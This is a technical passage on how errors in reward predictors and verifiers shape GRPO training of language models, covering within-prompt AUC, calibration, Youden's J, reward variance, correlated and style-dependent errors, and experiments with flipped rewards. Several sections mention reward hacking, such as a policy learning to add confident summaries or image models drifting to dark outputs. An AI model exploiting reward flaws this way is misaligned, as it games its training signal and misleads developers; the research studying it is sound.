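On these benchmarks, a good predictor worked about as well as the tests, and combining the two gave some further improvement. The weak predictor seriously harmed training, even though its best-of-n results were comparable. It is labelled "poorly calibrated", but its AUC was also lower, so calibration was only part of the problem.

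### The argument from misranked pairs

Shum and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to care about AUC. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each rollout's reward directly sets the weight of its update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \operatorname{mean}_i\big(r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\big)$$

When the reward predictor scores a correct rollout above a wrong one, the update favours the correct rollout over the wrong one, as it would with the true reward. The predictor reverses this order in a share $1-\text{AUC}$ of such pairs, and those pairs push the policy in the wrong direction. At an AUC of 0.77, that is 23% of pairs. The paper concludes that a low AUC makes training unstable, and suggests that the analysis extends to GRPO.

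Under GRPO, however, the argument applies only to pairs of rollouts from the same prompt, because GRPO subtracts the mean reward of each prompt's group. The AUC in the paper covers all 16,000 test rollouts together, 32 for each of 500 tasks. Each task has at most 16 × 16 = 256 pairs of one correct and one wrong rollout, so there are at most 128,000 such pairs within tasks. Flash succeeds in 51.6% of its attempts, so the pooled rollouts form about 64 million such pairs. At least 99.8% of the pairs behind Flash's AUC therefore compare rollouts of different tasks, and GRPO does not use those comparisons.

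A small example shows how far the two can diverge. Suppose that a policy succeeds on an easy prompt in 90% of attempts and on a hard prompt in 10%. A predictor gives every rollout of the easy prompt 0.9 and every rollout of the hard prompt 0.1, whatever the rollout contains. With 100 rollouts of each prompt, there are 100 correct and 100 wrong rollouts, which form 10,000 pairs:

- In 8,100 pairs, the correct rollout belongs to the easy prompt and the wrong one to the hard prompt, so the correct one scores higher.
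- In 100 pairs it is the other way round, and the wrong one scores higher.
- In the remaining 1,800 pairs, both belong to the same prompt and tie.

The pooled AUC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90. But the eight or sixteen scores in each group are identical, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

A predictor can also have a low pooled AUC and still give GRPO the right advantages. Suppose that it scores correct rollouts 0.4 and wrong ones 0.3 on the easy prompt, and 0.9 and 0.8 on the hard one. Most correct rollouts belong to the easy prompt and most wrong ones to the hard prompt, so the pooled AUC is only 0.19. Within each prompt, however, every correct rollout scores higher than every wrong one, and standard GRPO computes exactly the same advantages as it would from the true rewards.

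### Measuring accuracy within a prompt

Within-prompt AUC is a measure that matches GRPO. The developer computes AUC separately for each prompt that has both correct and wrong rollouts, then examines the distribution. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) did this for a reward model, using a rule-based verifier's verdicts as labels. The median was 0.92 but the mean was 0.79, because the model failed to separate correct from wrong rollouts on some prompts. The policy would get useless or misleading updates on those prompts, which an average hides.

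A comparison by Shum and colleagues suggests that pooling matters in practice, because two predictors with almost the same pooled AUC differed widely in how well they picked good rollouts. On Flash's rollouts, an earlier predictor called the SWE-Gym verifier had a pooled AUC of 0.776, and the final SWE-RM predictor had 0.783. Choosing the best of 32 rollouts with SWE-RM solved 62.0% of tasks. Choosing with the SWE-Gym verifier solved 51.2%, no better than a single attempt at 51.6%. The SWE-Gym verifier had a context window of 32,000 tokens, too short for many coding sessions, which may explain part of the gap.

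Real predictors' scores depend on the prompt as well as the rollout. *Poolwise* (2026) split 356 prompts at their median length and found that all 17 released reward models gave lower average scores to responses on the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Some of this gap may exist because the responses to longer prompts were worse. Either way, a difference in average score between prompts can raise or lower pooled AUC without affecting GRPO.

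Problem difficulty distorts error rates in a similar way. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested 15 verifiers in three domains and found that they recognised correct responses more often on easier problems, but difficulty had no systematic effect on how often they caught wrong ones. Most correct rollouts in a pooled test come from easy prompts, so the pooled false-negative rate understates how often a verifier rejects correct rollouts on hard prompts, where the policy produces few correct rollouts to learn from.

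Even within a prompt, AUC measures only the share of pairs in the right order, not how far apart the scores are. Suppose a group has four correct rollouts, all scored 0.6, and four wrong ones scored 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0. The correct rollout scores higher in 12 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. But the group mean is 0.6125, so all four correct rollouts get slightly negative advantages. In standard GRPO, the wrong rollout scored 1.0 gets an advantage of 2.52 and is the only one the update reinforces.

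Best-of-n selection would reveal this error. Shum and colleagues also note that a wrong rollout can dominate the update when it has the highest score. The developer can also compare the average scores of correct and wrong rollouts within each group, because the difference determines whether the advantages favour the correct rollouts overall. In this example the difference is −0.025. For a predictor that only accepts or rejects, the expected difference is Youden's index $J$.

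None of these comparisons covers groups whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong. A continuous predictor still produces an update in such groups, so the spread of its scores there is worth measuring separately.

### When calibration matters

Calibration has a looser connection to GRPO. Suppose that the predictor multiplies every score in a group by the same positive number $b$ and adds a constant $a$. In standard GRPO both cancel:

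$$\frac{(a+b\,r_i)-\operatorname{mean}(a+b\,r)}{\operatorname{std}(a+b\,r)}=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

Halving every score from a well-calibrated predictor would turn 0.9 into 0.45 and ruin its calibration, but it would not change the advantages in GRPO. In Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to every score also leaves the advantages unchanged, but halving the scores would halve them.

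Shum and colleagues argue that a perfectly calibrated predictor produces, on average, the same update as the true reward. The two-prompt example contradicts this. Exactly 90% of the rollouts that score 0.9 are correct, as are 10% of those that score 0.1, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated, yet it produces no update. Calibration only requires scores to be right on average across all rollouts with the same score, so a calibrated predictor can still fail to distinguish a correct rollout from a wrong one on the same prompt.

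Calibration matters in some designs. With a fixed acceptance threshold, shifting all the scores up or down changes which rollouts get a reward. When a developer adds the predictor's score to another reward, as in the combined runs, the score's scale determines its influence. Stretching some gaps between scores more than others also changes the relative advantages, even if the order stays the same.

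The training runs can't show how much of the damage came from poor calibration. Predictor B had a lower AUC as well as a higher calibration error. The poorly calibrated predictor in the main runs also differed from the good one in its training data, which consisted of only 5,000 examples, all written by Claude on one task collection. A cleaner experiment would be to distort the good predictor's scores without changing their order, then train a policy on them.

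### Accuracy on published benchmarks

Many developers use a ready-made predictor and rely on its published accuracy. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers that compare a response with a reference answer. GPT-4o labelled each training response twice, and people checked the harder maths problems and the cases where the two labels disagreed. The smallest verifier, with 0.5 billion parameters, judged 96.9% of the test responses correctly, and 95.5% on question sets absent from its training data.

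Math-Verify, the rule-based program, scored 65.9% and 55.5% on the same two tests. Much of that gap comes from question types it was not built for. On maths questions alone, it scored 86.7% and 87.7%. Chen and colleagues did not train a policy with their verifiers.

Accuracy also depends on how many of the test responses are correct. On the maths part of the second test, another rule-based checker, DeepSeek Math Verify, had 79.8% accuracy but an F1 score of only 11.7%. F1 combines the share of accepted responses that are correct with the share of correct responses that the checker accepts. When most responses are wrong, a checker can reach high accuracy by rejecting nearly everything, but the policy would learn almost nothing from it as a reward.

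*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by giving each of 1,000 questions one correct and one wrong response, so accuracy equals $(1+J)/2$. The smallest xVerify model scored 82.5% here, which corresponds to a $J$ of 0.65 and is well below its score on its own test set.

A harder set consists of 1,000 responses on which five strong models had split three to two. Of these, 709 are wrong, so rejecting every response would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B only 54.7%. The best verifiers reached 87.9%.

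These verifiers are much less accurate without reference answers. When Yan and colleagues removed the reference answers from the balanced set, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and Qwen3-4B's from 92.0% to 74.4%. Published accuracy measured with reference answers is therefore a poor guide to a verifier's accuracy without them.

Yan and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with GRPO, using five verifiers as rewards. The two most accurate, gpt-oss-20b (94.8% on the balanced set) and Qwen3-4B (92.0%), gave significant gains on three maths tests. Weaker verifiers could leave the policy worse than before training. The least accurate of the five, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 61.0%, or a $J$ of 0.22.

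Offline accuracy can therefore separate good verifiers from bad ones, but five verifiers are too few to show whether a difference of one or two points matters. Yan and colleagues add that their benchmarks don't test for reward hacking, so a verifier could score well and still have a flaw that the policy learns to exploit.

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found a case where the less accurate judge gave more consistent gains. For each instruction, a language model wrote a list of yes-or-no requirements. A 72-billion-parameter judge, helped by small checking programs, graded each response against the list. On RewardBench, a benchmark of pairwise comparisons, this method scored 88.5% on reasoning and 80.7% on difficult chat, while the reward model Skywork-27B scored 98.1% and 89.9%.

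Training reversed that order on instruction-following tests, where checklists did better than Skywork. On FollowBench, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 71.4% to 75.3% after training with checklists and fell to 69.5% after training with Skywork. Skywork did better on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat quality, raising the win rate from 33.5% to 44.8%, compared with 36.2% for checklists.

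In one example, a user asked for a sentence containing the word "dense", and two responses met the request. Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. In GRPO, a large difference in reward between two equally good rollouts would train the policy towards one wording.

However, the study trained with direct preference optimisation instead of GRPO. That method learns from pairs of better and worse responses collected in advance and uses scores only to choose and order the pairs, so the result may not apply to GRPO.

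### Reward variance

Accuracy leaves out how strongly a predictor separates the rollouts that a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured this as reward variance, the variance of the scores over the policy's own rollouts of a prompt. If those scores are nearly equal, the gradient is small, and they prove that it can't grow quickly. With an average reward variance of $V$ at the start, the time needed for a given improvement is at least

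$$t \ge C\,V^{-1/3}$$

where $C$ depends on the policy, the size of the improvement and the weight of the KL penalty. Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum time. Ranking accuracy doesn't prevent the problem, because a predictor can put every rollout in the right order with tiny gaps between the scores. For best-of-n selection, the same predictor would be ideal.

The experiments used a strong reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and measured every other predictor against it. The predictors learned from different mixes of the policy's own outputs and outputs from a public dataset. One further predictor was the stand-in itself with the gaps between its scores compressed.

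| Reward | Reward variance | Ranking accuracy on the policy's outputs | Ranking accuracy on the public dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on the public dataset | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

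The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate predictors did. For the first couple of epochs, one predictor improved the policy more than the true reward did. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with accuracy on the public dataset. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

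These correlations come from six reward models, one of which was built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Over longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner with the learned predictors and sometimes fell.

The result doesn't transfer directly to standard GRPO. Razin and colleagues ran these experiments with RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Standard GRPO does divide by it, so compressing all the scores in a group by the same factor has no effect. However, the division can enlarge meaningless differences, and *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) drops it for this reason when it trains with a continuous reward.

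Counting the groups that produce an update is also not enough. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) measures the share of prompts whose rewards vary between rollouts. This share is informative for a right-or-wrong check, where variation means that some rollouts succeeded and others failed. But a continuous predictor gives slightly different scores to almost any two rollouts, so its share will be close to 100% even if the differences are meaningless.

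Reward variance also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and the reward model that gave the largest gain in true reward differed from policy to policy. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in predicted reward, but it was too inaccurate for that rise to carry over to the true reward. A developer therefore can't choose a predictor from a leaderboard alone, and needs labelled groups of rollouts from the policy that the predictor will train. Results on those rollouts apply only to the policy as it was when it generated them.

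## How prediction errors enter the GRPO update

*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) points out that GRPO averages noisy rewards over a group of rollouts before taking a gradient step. How much of an error remains after averaging depends on what the error is related to. The easiest case to analyse is a predictor whose mistakes depend only on whether the rollout is correct.

### Errors that depend only on correctness

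Suppose that the predictor accepts every wrong rollout with the same probability $f$, its false-positive rate, and rejects every correct one with the same probability, its false-negative rate. Let $r_i$ be the true reward of rollout $i$ and $\hat r_i$ the predicted one. A wrong rollout has an expected predicted reward of $f$. A correct one has an expected predicted reward of one minus the false-negative rate, which equals $f+J$. Both cases fit one formula:

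$$E[\hat r_i] = f + J\,r_i$$

The expected group mean is $f + J\operatorname{mean}(r)$. Subtracting it removes $f$:

$$E[\hat r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\hat r)] = J\,\big(r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)\big)$$

The left side is the expected Dr. GRPO advantage, so errors of this kind shrink every expected advantage by the factor $J$ without changing its sign. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, $J$ is 0.7. In a group with three correct rollouts out of eight, the average advantages fall from 0.625 and −0.375 to 0.44 and −0.26. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that the gradient is also $J$ times the gradient under the true reward.

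Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and errors change that too. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability $p$, the true rewards have a standard deviation of $\sigma=\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The predictor accepts a share $q=f+Jp$ of the rollouts, so the predicted rewards have a standard deviation of $\hat\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. El Mansouri and colleagues show that the GRPO gradient is then multiplied by

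$$\alpha = J\,\frac{\sigma}{\hat\sigma}$$

This factor is also the correlation between predicted and true rewards on the prompt. The table lists it for the example predictor and for three public reward models whose error rates El Mansouri and colleagues measured.

| Predictor | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | $J$ | $\alpha$ at 5% success | $\alpha$ at 50% | $\alpha$ at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
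| Example | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| AceMath-7B-RM (maths) | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM (maths) | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| RM-Mistral-7B (code) | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

At a 50% success rate, the true and observed standard deviations are almost equal and $\alpha$ is close to $J$. At 5%, the true rewards vary little ($\sigma = 0.22$), but the example predictor's false positives raise the observed standard deviation to 0.34, and dividing by this larger value weakens the update further. AceMath-7B-RM has a lower $J$ than the example predictor but a higher $\alpha$ on hard prompts, because it accepts so few wrong rollouts. $J$ alone is therefore not enough to rank predictors for standard GRPO.

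The real error rates may be higher than those in the table. El Mansouri and colleagues made the wrong solutions by changing numbers in correct maths solutions and adding bugs to correct code. A policy's own mistakes could be harder to spot than these.

The formula for $\alpha$ also assumes a group large enough for its mean and standard deviation to match the prompt's true values. Averaging over all possible groups of eight changes the example predictor's factors from 0.45, 0.70 and 0.36 to 0.63, 0.70 and 0.58. The relative loss is smaller because perfect rewards are also less useful in small groups. At 5% success, 66% of groups of eight contain no correct rollout, so perfect rewards produce no update from them.

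AdamW, the usual optimiser, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so a smaller gradient doesn't always mean a smaller step. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) shows that, without a KL penalty, multiplying all rewards by the same number therefore leaves training practically unchanged. Prediction errors, however, shrink the average gradient but not the random variation around it, and AdamW can't restore the ratio between the two. Restoring it would take roughly $1/\alpha^2$ times as many rollouts. In large groups, the example predictor would need about twice as many at a 50% success rate, five times as many at 5% and nearly eight times as many at 95%.

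### From one update to a whole run

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this result into an equation for the course of training. In its simplest form, the policy gives either a correct or a wrong answer to one prompt. The probability $w$ of a wrong answer changes over training time $t$ as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\hat\sigma}\,\big[w(1-w)\big]^2$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. $J/\hat\sigma$ is the difference between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts. The factor $w(1-w)$ appears twice, for two reasons. The policy learns from the contrast between correct and wrong rollouts, and there is little contrast when nearly all of them are of one kind. And a probability near 0 or 1 barely moves when the network's underlying score for that answer changes.

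Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction:

- If $J>0$, wrong answers become rarer and the policy approaches perfect accuracy.
- If $J=0$, there is no systematic change, only random drift.
- If $J<0$, wrong answers take over.

The same rule holds in the full version of the model, which has several correct and several wrong ways to answer. Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors change how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up.

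According to the equation, a policy trained with the example predictor, starting from half wrong answers, needs 1.7 times as long as with perfect rewards to get down to 10% wrong, 3.3 times as long to reach 1%, and 9 times as long to reach 0.1%. With perfect rewards, the standard deviation shrinks as wrong answers become rare, so each remaining one gets a larger penalty. False negatives prevent this by keeping the standard deviation high. Here too, the effect is stronger in large groups. In a group of eight, the penalty for a single wrong rollout can't exceed 2.65, and the slowdown levels off at about 1.8 times.

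Learning speed also depends on the mix of false positives and false negatives. Suppose one predictor with $J=0.3$ makes only false negatives and another with the same $J$ makes only false positives. On a prompt with 10% success, the policy learns 2.6 times as fast from the first predictor as from the second in large groups, and 1.3 times as fast in groups of eight. At 90% success, it learns faster from the second. Rad and colleagues also found false positives more harmful at this $J$ when they trained a policy that started at about 13% accuracy. Under Dr. GRPO, the two predictors would produce the same average update.

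### The end point under a KL penalty

The equation above leaves out the KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues include it and derive the success rate $p^*$ at which the policy settles. Apart from a small constant for numerical stability, their result amounts to

$$\log\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} + \frac{J}{\beta\,\hat\sigma}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's success rate, $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, and $\hat\sigma$ takes its value at $p^*$. The reward pulls the policy away from the reference model and the penalty pulls it back. Prediction errors weaken only the pull of the reward, so the two balance at a lower success rate than with perfect rewards. As long as $J$ is positive, the policy still ends above the reference model. But more training doesn't close the gap to the clean result.

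The gap depends heavily on $\beta$. If the reference model succeeds 30% of the time, the formula with $\beta=0.5$ gives a final success rate of almost 100% under perfect rewards and 91% under the example predictor. With $\beta=0.04$, the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, both rates are above 99.99%.

Rad and colleagues also derive an end point that depends on $J$ once they add a penalty, so the two papers don't contradict each other. They differ on how far a weak penalty moves that end point. In Rad and colleagues' analysis, the reward has less influence on the update as wrong answers become rare, so even a small $\beta$ stops the policy earlier. Both analyses describe where training would settle if it ran long enough. Gupta and Joshi note that under a fixed training budget, random errors can lower the final accuracy simply because training ends before the policy reaches that point.

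### False positives in all-wrong groups

All these results are averages over many groups, and single groups can look very different. If all eight rollouts are wrong, perfect rewards produce no update. If the predictor accepts one of them by mistake, that rollout gets an advantage of 2.65 and the other seven get −0.38. When a reward is either 0 or 1, the advantage of an accepted rollout depends only on the numbers of accepted and rejected rollouts in its group:

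$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{rejected}}{\text{accepted}}}$$

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses this relation to criticise the large advantage GRPO gives a rare correct answer that the policy reached by luck. The update also reinforces a false positive more strongly the rarer it is within its group. When one rollout in a group of eight is accepted, Dr. GRPO gives it an advantage of 0.875 and the others −0.125.

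If the policy never solves a prompt, a false-positive rate of 0.1 means that 57% of groups of eight rollouts contain at least one false positive. On prompts that the policy always solves, 83% of such groups contain at least one rejected correct rollout when the false-negative rate is 0.2. If only one rollout in the group is rejected, it gets an advantage of −2.65.

On a prompt with 5% success, 70% of the rollouts that the example predictor accepts are wrong. The average update still favours correct answers, because the predictor accepts 80% of correct rollouts and only 10% of wrong ones. But that average only shows over many groups, and until then most positive advantages go to wrong rollouts.

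Errors also change which groups produce an update, since a group produces one only if its rewards vary. On the same prompt, rewards vary within 34% of groups when they are perfect and within 69% when they come from the example predictor. More than half of the groups in that 69% contain no correct rollout.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the mean reward of a group with mixed rewards is a biased estimate of a prompt's difficulty, even when the rewards are perfect. A mixed group of eight rollouts has a mean reward of at least 0.125. On a prompt with a 5% success rate, the mean rewards of such groups average 0.149, so the baseline is too high. Before any division by the standard deviation, a correct rollout gets an average advantage of 0.83, compared with 0.95 if GRPO subtracted the true success rate. On easy prompts, wrong rollouts get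 penalties that are too small. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

The paper acknowledges that the baseline is right on average over all groups, including those that produce no update. Over all these groups, and without the division, the average update is seven eighths of the ideal one at every level of difficulty. The balance between prompts therefore changes only if the training program discards groups that produce no update and samples replacements. If a predictor supplies the rewards, its errors partly determine which groups are kept.

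### Small gaps between scores

In standard GRPO, small gaps between continuous scores can produce advantages as large as wide gaps do, even when every rollout is correct. Scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94 produce advantages of −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, the same as scores of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that in a group of two, the reward term depends only on which output scores higher. The higher-scoring output gets an advantage of 1 and the other gets −1, however small the difference between their scores.

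*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) describes the problem by splitting the score into the true quality $u_i$ and noise with variance $\tau^2$. The variance of the scores in a group is then about $\operatorname{Var}(u)+\tau^2$, and noise accounts for this share of the squared advantages:

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\operatorname{Var}(u)+\tau^2}$$

Suppose the predictor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.01. Noise makes up less than 0.1% of the squared advantages in a group where half the rollouts are correct and score around 0.9 while the rest score around 0.1, but 100% in a group where all rollouts are equally good. Standard GRPO gives both groups the same total weight. As the policy improves, more groups contain only correct rollouts, so the noisy groups become more common.

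*RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, proves a related bound on the error of the GRPO gradient estimate. For a given amount of noise, the minimum mean squared error is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards on that prompt, so halving their standard deviation quadruples the minimum.

The paper on diversity and quality also tested the effect by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended prompts using a preference-trained reward model, with and without the division by the standard deviation. Dropping the division raised the win rate on AlpacaEval from 57.0% to 61.2%, and the creative-writing score on Arena-Hard, another chat benchmark, from 61.1% to 68.1%. GPT-4o judged both. In maths, where a rule gave rewards of 0 or 1, the division made little difference. When the paper's own diversity reward was added, the creative-writing score was 0.9 points lower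 without the division, well within the margin of error.

The same amplification occurs in image generation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) observed that reward models give nearly identical scores to similar images for the same prompt, and called the resulting large advantages "illusory". With one reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark, and training with another produced oversaturated colours.

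To fix this, Wang and colleagues replace each image's score with its win rate in pairwise comparisons against the rest of the group. They attribute part of the improvement to the wider spread of win rates. In standard GRPO, however, a wider spread alone can't help. Four images in a clear order have win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which produce the same advantages as scores of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94. Any improvement has to come from a better ordering or different relative gaps. A comparison model that guesses between equally good images would still produce full-sized advantages.

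Most predictors have fixed weights and give the same text the same score every time, so calling their errors "noise" can mislead. A gap of 0.01 between two correct rollouts usually reflects a difference in wording, length or layout. The effect averages out over training if that difference is peculiar to one prompt, but if the predictor scores the same wording higher on every prompt, the amplified gap pushes the policy in the same direction in group after group.

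### Errors that rollouts share

Prediction errors do little harm if they only shift all the scores in a group by the same amount or make them all equal. The policy may learn nothing from that group, but the rewards don't push it in the wrong direction.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, analyse a worse error, which inverts a group by turning every reward $r$ into $1-r$ and so reverses the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $\varepsilon$, the average advantage is $1-2\varepsilon$ times the true one, again a factor of $J$. The average gradient shrinks by the same factor as long as clipping doesn't interfere.

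Reward errors that flip a whole group together give the same expected reward as errors that flip each rollout independently at the same rate. Plesner and colleagues point out that the expected advantages can still differ, because dividing by the standard deviation is nonlinear. The difference is tiny in a group with three correct rollouts out of eight and an error rate of 10%. The average advantage of a correct rollout falls from 1.29 to 1.03 with whole-group flips and to 1.04 with independent flips. But whole-group flips concentrate the errors in fewer groups, leaving 90% of groups untouched, compared with 43% for independent flips.

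Errors that affect only part of a group don't cancel. *TRUER* (2026), which corrects majority-vote rewards, gives the example of 32 rollouts in which 18 share a wrong answer, ten are correct and four have other wrong answers. A majority vote accepts the 18 and rejects the rest. Standard GRPO then gives each of the 18 an advantage of 0.88 and each correct rollout −1.13. In this group, the false-positive rate is 18/22 and the false-negative rate is 1, so $J$ is −0.82.

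GRPO compares rollouts of the same prompt, so the sign of $J$ matters for each prompt. Suppose a predictor is perfect on 80% of prompts and has a $J$ of −0.8 on the rest. Its average $J$ is 0.64, but updates from the remaining 20% of prompts push the policy towards wrong answers. Training on the other 80% may offset some of the damage, since all prompts train the same weights.

Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, tried to measure how strongly errors cluster. The study used 24,998 groups of eight maths rollouts from Qwen2.5-1.5B and four rule-based checkers. The correlation between the errors of two rollouts in the same group was 0.53. By the standard formula for clustered samples, eight rollouts then carry as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent ones:

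$$\frac{8}{1+7\times 0.53} = 1.70$$

The correlation between errors depended strongly on the form of the answer. Errors were uncorrelated for answers with text units, while the correlation was 0.09 for answers with trailing spaces, 0.47 for fractions, 0.59 for other symbolic expressions and 0.69 for square roots. One reason for the correlation is that correct rollouts of a prompt share the same answer, so a parser that can't read it may reject them all. A false-negative rate of 20% can therefore mean that a fifth of the prompts provide no training signal, or that every prompt loses a fifth of its correct rollouts, with the same $J$ in both cases.

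The figure of 0.53 is probably too high as a measure of checker errors alone. Xin warns that pooling prompts of different difficulty creates correlation even if errors are independent within each prompt. The calculation also used the checkers' verdicts rather than the human labels that Xin collected for another part of the study, so it may partly reflect whether the policy's answers were right. The figure of 1.7 doesn't measure the error in the advantages, because an error shared by all eight rollouts cancels out. Xin didn't train a policy, and Gupta and Joshi list the interaction between correlated errors and group size as an open problem.

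### Errors that follow length or style

The group mean can't remove an error that depends on a feature which only some of the rollouts have. Let $h_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ has the feature and 0 otherwise, and suppose that the predictor adds $b$ to the expected reward when it is present. The expected Dr. GRPO advantage becomes

$$J\,\big(r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)\big) + b\,\big(h_i-\operatorname{mean}(h)\big)$$

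The second term has the same sign in every group where the feature varies, so using more prompts or larger groups makes its estimate more precise but doesn't average it out.

For example, suppose half of all rollouts end with a confident summary, whether or not they are correct. The predictor accepts 20% of the wrong rollouts with a summary and none of those without one. Its false-positive rate is still 0.1. With a false-negative rate of 0.2 in both cases, its $J$ is still 0.7. But in a group of eight wrong rollouts, four of them with a summary, those four get an average advantage of 0.1 and the other four get −0.1. If the false positives were random, all eight averages would be zero.

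The strength of the push towards a feature is its covariance with the predicted reward. For correctness, this is $Jp(1-p)$. For the summary, it is $0.2 \times (1-p) \times 0.25$, where 0.2 is the difference in acceptance rates between wrong rollouts with and without the summary, $1-p$ is the share of wrong rollouts, and 0.25 is the variance of a feature that half the rollouts have.

| Success rate | Push towards correct answers | Push towards summaries |
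|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.033 | 0.048 |
| 50% | 0.175 | 0.025 |

On the hard prompt, the policy learns to write summaries faster than it learns to solve the problem, even though the false-positive rate and $J$ are the same as in the earlier example.

Standard GRPO can add a length effect to this. Fontana and colleagues show that its division by length biases the tokens that all rollouts of a prompt share, such as an opening phrase. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so a shared opening should get no net update. But if the predictor accepts three rollouts of 500 tokens and rejects five of 1,000, the division gives each token of an accepted rollout twice the weight it would have in a rejected one, and the update reinforces the opening. A predictor that wrongly favours short rollouts will cause this bias repeatedly in standard GRPO, but not in Dr. GRPO.

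GRPO stops pushing the policy towards summaries once every rollout has one, because the feature no longer varies within a group. By then the predictor accepts 20% of all wrong rollouts, up from 10%, and its $J$ has fallen from 0.7 to 0.6.

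## What errors cost when the policy cannot exploit them

Randomly flipped verdicts don't depend on what the policy wrote, and a wrong answer key for one problem doesn't help the policy on others, so neither gives it a general error to exploit. For random errors, the theory predicts that the policy still learns in the right direction, but more slowly, as long as $J$ is positive. Several groups have tested how far this holds by training policies on rewards with known errors.

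### Random errors in code rewards

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems using standard GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests gave the true verdict on each rollout, and the training program then flipped verdicts independently at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run, or two passes through the data. Before training, the policy solved 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

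| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The sign of $J$ determined the direction, as predicted. The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is surprisingly complete for such a small negative value. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy may write longer rollouts, which exceed the length limit and automatically get a reward of zero. That would add false negatives and lower $J$ further.

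At $J=0.3$, the policy gained less with false positives than with false negatives. The paper links this to its formula for late training, but the formula predicts the opposite. In it, the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ without false negatives and as $1/t$ with them, so the policy should improve faster when the predictor makes only false positives.

The early phase of training offers a better explanation. As the previous section showed, a policy trained with standard GRPO learns faster from a predictor that makes only false negatives when most rollouts are wrong. In large groups at a 12.8% success rate, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong rollouts is 2.3 times as wide with false negatives.

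Groups with no correct rollouts add to the difference. With a false-positive rate of 0.7, 94% of such groups of eight get mixed rewards, and the resulting updates are pure noise. With only false negatives, all eight rewards are zero and the group causes no update. Both explanations apply only while the policy fails most of the time.

### Flips per rollout and per group

Plesner and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and varied which verdicts flip together. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The reward is the share of a problem's three unit tests that the rollout passes. A rollout without a code block gets −0.25, which the flips never change.

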